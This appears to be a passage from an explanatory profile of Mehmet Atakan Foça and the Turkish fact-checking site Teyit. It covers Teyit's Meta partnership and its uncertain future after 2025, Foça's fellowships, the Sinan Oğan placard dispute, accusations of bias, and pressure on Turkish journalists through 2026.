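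According to Foça, Teyit identified more than 18,000 links containing misinformation over seven years. That is about 214 a month, several times the number of articles Teyit was publishing, probably because many links repeated the same false story and one investigation could cover them all.

The programme partly answered the doubts Adıyaman heard about whether corrections reach the right people, because its labels appear on the posts themselves. In a statement published by XYZ, Demagog, a Polish fact-checking organisation that also works with Meta, cites a 2024 analysis of 21 experiments in which warnings reduced belief in false information by an average of 27.6 percent and sharing by 24.7 percent. Demagog has an interest in defending the programme, but the figures come from experiments. Those reports include no separate test of Teyit's labels, so the results make it plausible that its ratings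 had an effect but do not establish how large it was in Turkey.

The partnership also gave publishers a stronger reason to dispute Teyit's verdicts. A website can ignore an ordinary Teyit article it disagrees with, but a "false" rating may reduce the number of people who see the site's posts on Facebook. Teyit's dispute procedure therefore includes Facebook's own appeal process as a last resort.

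Meta paid Teyit to rate posts on Meta's own platforms, which is a potential conflict of interest. Teyit's rules keep funders out of editorial decisions, and Meta seems to have little to gain from a particular verdict on a Turkish photo. The money could more plausibly steer Teyit towards checking claims that circulate on Facebook and Instagram. Most of the items in Gül's sample from late 2023 had circulated on X, which is some evidence against this. The same claims may also have been on Facebook, however, so the sample does not rule it out.

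Foça wrote that the partnership helped Teyit "build a strong financial model" and that the money went into programmes addressing the wider causes of misinformation. This answers Saka's 2018 question about spending only in general terms. The model's strength depended on Meta's willingness to keep funding it.

### Meta's decision of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States and replace it with user-written notes similar to X's Community Notes. Foça's letter followed within days. He described Meta as withdrawing "starting in the US" and wrote that Teyit would lose at least half of its revenue that year. He asked readers for regular donations through Patreon so that Teyit could keep its 15 full-time employees and continue its current work.

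Foça's prediction went further than Meta's announcement. Meta had decided to stop only in the United States, and Foça did not mention any notice ending Teyit's contract. He may have expected the change to reach Turkey within months, or known something about the contract that he did not disclose. He was also asking for donations, which gave him a reason to prepare readers for the worst.

Two days after the announcement, the IFCN warned in *An open letter to Mark Zuckerberg from the world’s fact-checkers* (2025) that Meta's decision threatened to undo nearly a decade of progress. Daily Sabah reported that some of the network's 170 members faced staff cuts and possible closure.

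Meta ended its work with fact-checkers in the United States in April 2025. About a year after the original announcement, its press office told XYZ that the new system still applied only there and that nothing had changed in other markets. Meta was then working with fact-checking organisations in more than 100 countries. Teyit's contract may well have remained in place through 2025, along with the income Foça expected to lose. But Meta was answering questions about Poland and the rest of Europe, and did not mention Teyit or Turkey. A programme can also continue in a country with a different partner or a smaller budget.

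Teyit's contract with Meta is also less secure than those of Meta's partners in the European Union. Mikołaj Rogalewicz, a disinformation expert who spoke to XYZ, thinks EU law is one of the main reasons Meta has kept the fact-checking programme in Europe. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to manage the risks they create and submit to independent audits. The European Commission has said that Meta should assess the risks before it drops fact-checkers in the EU. Turkey is not a member, so Meta could end its contract with Teyit without that assessment.

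## Fellowships, public views and political pressure

Ashoka elected Foça a fellow in 2017, the year before Teyit began working with Facebook. Ashoka gives its fellowships to people, not organisations, and looks for those whose new approaches to social problems could spread. The announcement in Turkey followed on 16 April 2018. According to Sivil Sayfalar, Foça said at the ceremony that joining the network "has given us power and courage", and that Teyit's dream was an internet where information spread more democratically and people could find the truth more easily.

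### Why Ashoka chose him

Ashoka chose Foça because it thought he was changing how people relate to the media. Readers who had only consumed the news would learn to check it and hold outlets responsible for mistakes. Teyit would teach them by publishing guides and involving them in its investigations. It would also write a curriculum for schools and universities, and train data journalists, digital agencies and lawyers, who could then train others.

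Foça also wanted to help others start projects against misinformation. He had already brought fact-checkers, journalists and academics together in what Ashoka called a "brain team", and he planned to recruit leading psychologists and sociologists to study the problem in Turkey.

Ashoka's figures for Teyit's progress are less convincing than the plan. Ashoka wrote that 10,000 people regularly sent in and verified information, but Poynter (2018) reported that in its first year Teyit received 7,628 messages from 5,652 people. At least 65 percent of those people must have written only once. Teyit did not have 10,000 regular correspondents, though Ashoka may have counted people who took part in other ways, such as by replying to posts.

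Ashoka also credited Teyit with prompting apologies from news organisations such as Al Jazeera and CNN Türk, and wrote that high-school students were setting up "Teyit corners" across the country. Both would be better signs of change than a count of users, because they involve people outside Teyit acting differently. Ashoka gave no dates or details for either claim.

### Later awards and roles

JCI Türkiye, the Turkish branch of an international network for young professionals, named Foça one of the most successful young people of 2020, according to the biography that accompanies his talk "Derinlik". The only other awards the biography lists are from Ashoka and Transparency International.

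Foça gave the nearly 52-minute talk for CreativeMornings, a series of free morning lectures in which speakers in different cities address the same theme, in this case depth. If the biography dates from the same time, he gave the talk in 2020 or later.

By then he was also part of Factory, Teyit's incubator for new media organisations, which continued the third part of the plan Ashoka had praised. The Turkish version of the biography describes him as a partner in Fayn Prodüksiyon, a media production business, and in Impact Hub Ankara, part of an international network of workspaces for social enterprises. The English version describes him only as "a part of" both.

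The difference matters because Teyit told JTI in 2022 that its owner had not founded or owned any other company. Foça may have been a partner without holding shares, or his role may have changed between the two statements. In 2023 he called Fayn, which publishes explanatory journalism, Teyit's "sister organisation".

Foça does not seem to have held a post at the IFCN or spoken at Global Fact, its annual conference. The Turks who ran the network came from another site, Doğruluk Payı. Baybars Örsek, the former IFCN director, led that site from 2014 to 2019 (Poynter, *Baybars Örsek*). Ferdi Ferhat Özsoy, one of its co-founders, joined the IFCN in 2020 and became deputy director in June 2023 (Poynter, *Ferdi Ferhat Özsoy*).

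Apart from its accreditation, Teyit's own links with the IFCN were Çavuş's 2017 fellowship and the matching grant for its crowdfunding campaign about vaccine myths. Poynter (2020) put the grant at $3,191. If the IFCN matched the donations one for one, the 234 donors gave an average of about $14.

### Readers as fact-checkers

Foça told Marketing Türkiye in 2023 that Teyit's mission was to create a world where everyone is a fact-checker. He accepted that this might sound utopian, but argued that fact-checking is a skill as ordinary and necessary as using a mobile phone. Teyit planned to open an online learning platform soon afterwards.

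Readers had also helped Teyit decide what to do. In January 2018 Foça told Poynter that Teyit had from the beginning collected data on what circulated on its networks. "We aim to create baseline data to understand what should Teyit.org change," he said. This role for readers is more modest than the one Ashoka described, and the message counts support it better. Thousands of messages about doubtful photos can show editors what worries people, even though sending one in does not make someone a fact-checker.

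During the Covid-19 pandemic, Foça called cooperation between fact-checkers "essential" in Ashoka's *Misinformation Spreads Faster Than Coronavirus*. He said Teyit was in daily contact with other members of the IFCN and the Coronavirus Facts Alliance, a group of fact-checking organisations that shared their work on the virus. False claims could easily spread between countries and languages. Fact-checkers therefore tried to predict when a claim would peak, because a correction that came too late could not prevent the harm.

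This is a good argument for sharing work on a pandemic, because people in many countries see the same false cures and theories. It applies less well to a Turkish politician's speech, which nobody abroad is likely to have checked.

### Misinformation as a problem of the whole system

Foça does not think readers can solve the problem of false information alone. He told Marketing Türkiye that false information spreads beyond the screen, settles in society and becomes part of its memory, and he described Teyit as an objection to this "at the level of the system". He wanted social media companies to adopt policies that deal directly with false information. He also said that someone needed to expose who funded disinformation and that journalists needed to accept fact-checking as part of their profession.

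Teyit can train journalists and readers itself, but it cannot make platforms change their policies. It also earned money from the companies Foça was asking to do more. He named Meta and TikTok as partners that paid Teyit for third-party fact-checking.

Foça blamed the state of the Turkish press on the influence of politicians and business over media companies. He said that in a difficult economy, these companies seek clicks by publishing more work instead of better work. He was still hopeful, and cited Fayn and Aposto, a newsletter company, as proof that new outlets could work differently. However, he has ties to Fayn, so it is not an independent example, and he did not explain how either company covered its costs.

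Foça's answer for Teyit was to work more with brands. It had started Teyit for Business to protect companies from false claims that could damage their reputation or market value. QNB Finansbank had also sponsored its TikTok videos on digital literacy. Foça said sponsors could not interfere with the work. For example, Teyit would never confirm that a company's product tasted better, but the company could sponsor an article on common misconceptions.

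That rule covers advertising, but a damaging claim about one of Teyit's business clients would be harder to handle. If Teyit found the claim false, readers would have reason to wonder whether the client had paid for the verdict, and if it found the claim true, it would be publishing evidence against a customer. Foça promised editorial independence and transparency in general, but did not say whether Teyit would leave such claims to another fact-checker.

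### Rival fact-checkers and the 2023 election

Foça said Teyit was moving in the same direction as any fact-checker that was neutral, independent and open about its methods. But he complained that a growing number of organisations were calling themselves fact-checkers while serving political interests. Some, he said, were just Twitter accounts, and others accepted only official statements as the truth. He added that "even Anadolu Agency", Turkey's state news agency, now used the word *teyit* for its own service.

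He did not directly accuse the agency of serving political interests. *Din Haberciliğinde Dezenformasyon ve Doğrulama* (Geyik, 2025) compares how Teyit and the agency's own service, Teyit Hattı ("Confirmation Line"), handle false news about religion. Such disinformation often targets religious figures and institutions and deepens existing divisions.

Teyit also uses official documents, so the difference Foça had in mind is presumably that Teyit requires two pieces of evidence and can't settle a claim with an official statement alone. This matters most when the government made the claim.

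Foça said that President Erdoğan's use of a manipulated video at a rally during the 2023 election, along with bots, trolls and claims about deepfakes, showed how decisive disinformation could be. Yetkin Report (2023), a news site run by the journalist Murat Yetkin, reported that Erdoğan later admitted using fake videos at his rallies. "Montage or else, they made videos with PKK," he said of his opponents on live television on 22 May. His rival Kılıçdaroğlu called him a fraud. The admission supports Foça's claim about the video but not about its effect, since nobody has shown how many votes it changed.

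Foça was calmer about AI-generated content and warned against treating deepfakes as a bogeyman. He thought a public used to thinking critically would make it much harder for disinformation to affect elections.

### Acquittal on a propaganda charge

Foça had faced pressure from the authorities well before that election. In August 2019 Rappler reported that a court had acquitted him a month earlier of spreading "terrorist propaganda". Rappler did not name the court or describe the evidence. The case may have concerned Teyit's work, his other journalism or a post on his personal account.

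Other journalists fared worse on similar charges. Bianet (2019) counted twenty who were sentenced for propaganda for an illegal organisation between April and June of that year. Their prison terms totalled 32 years and 9 months, an average of nearly 20 months each. Ten journalists were acquitted in the same period, counting all types of charge. Foça therefore had good reason to take the case seriously, even if the evidence against him was weak.

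### The placard and Sinan Oğan

Within weeks of Foça's acquittal, a rumour linked him to the PKK. It followed a fact-check about a photo of a placard.

On 27 July 2019, people in Istanbul demonstrated against a government decision on Syrian refugees. A photo of one demonstrator, who seemed to be holding a placard that read "Türkler Defolsun!" ("Turks get out!"), went viral on Facebook. Two days after the rally, Teyit reported that the photo showed only part of the placard. The full placard attributed those words to Geert Wilders, a Dutch politician known for opposing Turkish migration, and "Syrians get out!" to Sinan Oğan, a former member of parliament for the right-wing Nationalist Movement Party. The demonstrator was comparing the two men to make a point about racism, but the cropping made the placard look like an attack on Turks.

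Oğan denied ever saying "Syrians get out". Teyit added his denial to its article, but he demanded that it also check whether the words on the placard were his. The request was reasonable because, by Rappler's account, Teyit had established what the placard said but not whether the quotation was genuine. Without a recording or document containing the phrase, Teyit could have said only that it had found no evidence that he had said it.

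Oğan then called Teyit biased in a series of posts. On 3 August he shared an article claiming that Foça was the son of Abdullah Öcalan, the founder of the PKK, which Turkey and the United States classify as a terrorist organisation. Oğan wrote that this was only a claim and that Teyit ought to check it. This wording let him share the rumour with his more than one million followers without saying that he believed it.

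Foça called it "the most absurd thing I have ever seen in this field" and said it was very dangerous for everyone at Teyit. On 5 August he replied on Twitter that Oğan was angry because Teyit often debunked claims about Syrian refugees, and that "bizarre and baseless claims" would not stop Teyit's work. The article Oğan had shared soon went offline, but his tweet was still up when Rappler reported on the dispute.

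Foça's explanation is plausible. Teyit had covered refugees since its first year, and Syrians were among the main subjects of its *insight report* (2017) on what its readers doubted. Oğan ran for president in 2023 as a nationalist backed by the ATA Alliance, according to DFRLab's *A snapshot of Turkey’s information environment prior to the presidential election* (2023). Yetkin Report described removing Syrian refugees as the alliance's main message and put his first-round vote at an unexpected 5 percent. He therefore campaigned for much the same thing as the placard, but none of this proves that he used its words in 2019.

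The attack did not harm Teyit's accreditation, which Uzunoğlu recommended renewing on 6 September 2019.

### Accusations of bias and foreign funding

Newspapers on both sides of Turkish politics have also criticised Teyit, including the pro-government papers Yeni Akit and Takvim. The opposition paper Sözcü complained in 2021 that Teyit had misjudged its stories on Facebook. Complaints from both sides do not show that Teyit is neutral, because it could still be unfair to one of them. Judging its fairness requires checking whether the disputed articles were right.

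Takvim's criticism came during a wider argument in July 2021 about foreign money in the Turkish media. Yetkin Report (2021) defended such funding that month, arguing that Turkish law did not forbid it and that a ban could also cut off money for projects run by the ruling party's own municipalities. The site said the authorities already had records of the payments and could investigate anything illegal. It said the problem would be "hiding the funding".

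Teyit does fairly well by that standard. It told JTI in 2022 that it had to disclose its finances and published the information on its website, which it began doing after Saka's 2017 assessment. Meta's payments are a stronger reason for concern about foreign influence than the grants, which were probably much smaller, but Meta and Teyit both publicly acknowledged their partnership.

### Pressure on journalists up to 2026

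There is no sign that prosecutors have brought another case against Foça, or one against Teyit, since his acquittal. Turkish journalists still face risks, however. The International Press Institute's *Press Freedom in Turkey Monthly Factsheet* (2026) recorded at least 18 press-freedom violations in June 2026, affecting 33 journalists, media workers or outlets. That was the highest number among the 13 European countries where monitors recorded violations that month.

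At least 28 journalists stood trial in Turkey that June, most on charges related to terrorism or defamation. Courts acquitted four and sentenced two, but adjourned 13 of the 18 cases, so most of the journalists were still waiting for a verdict.
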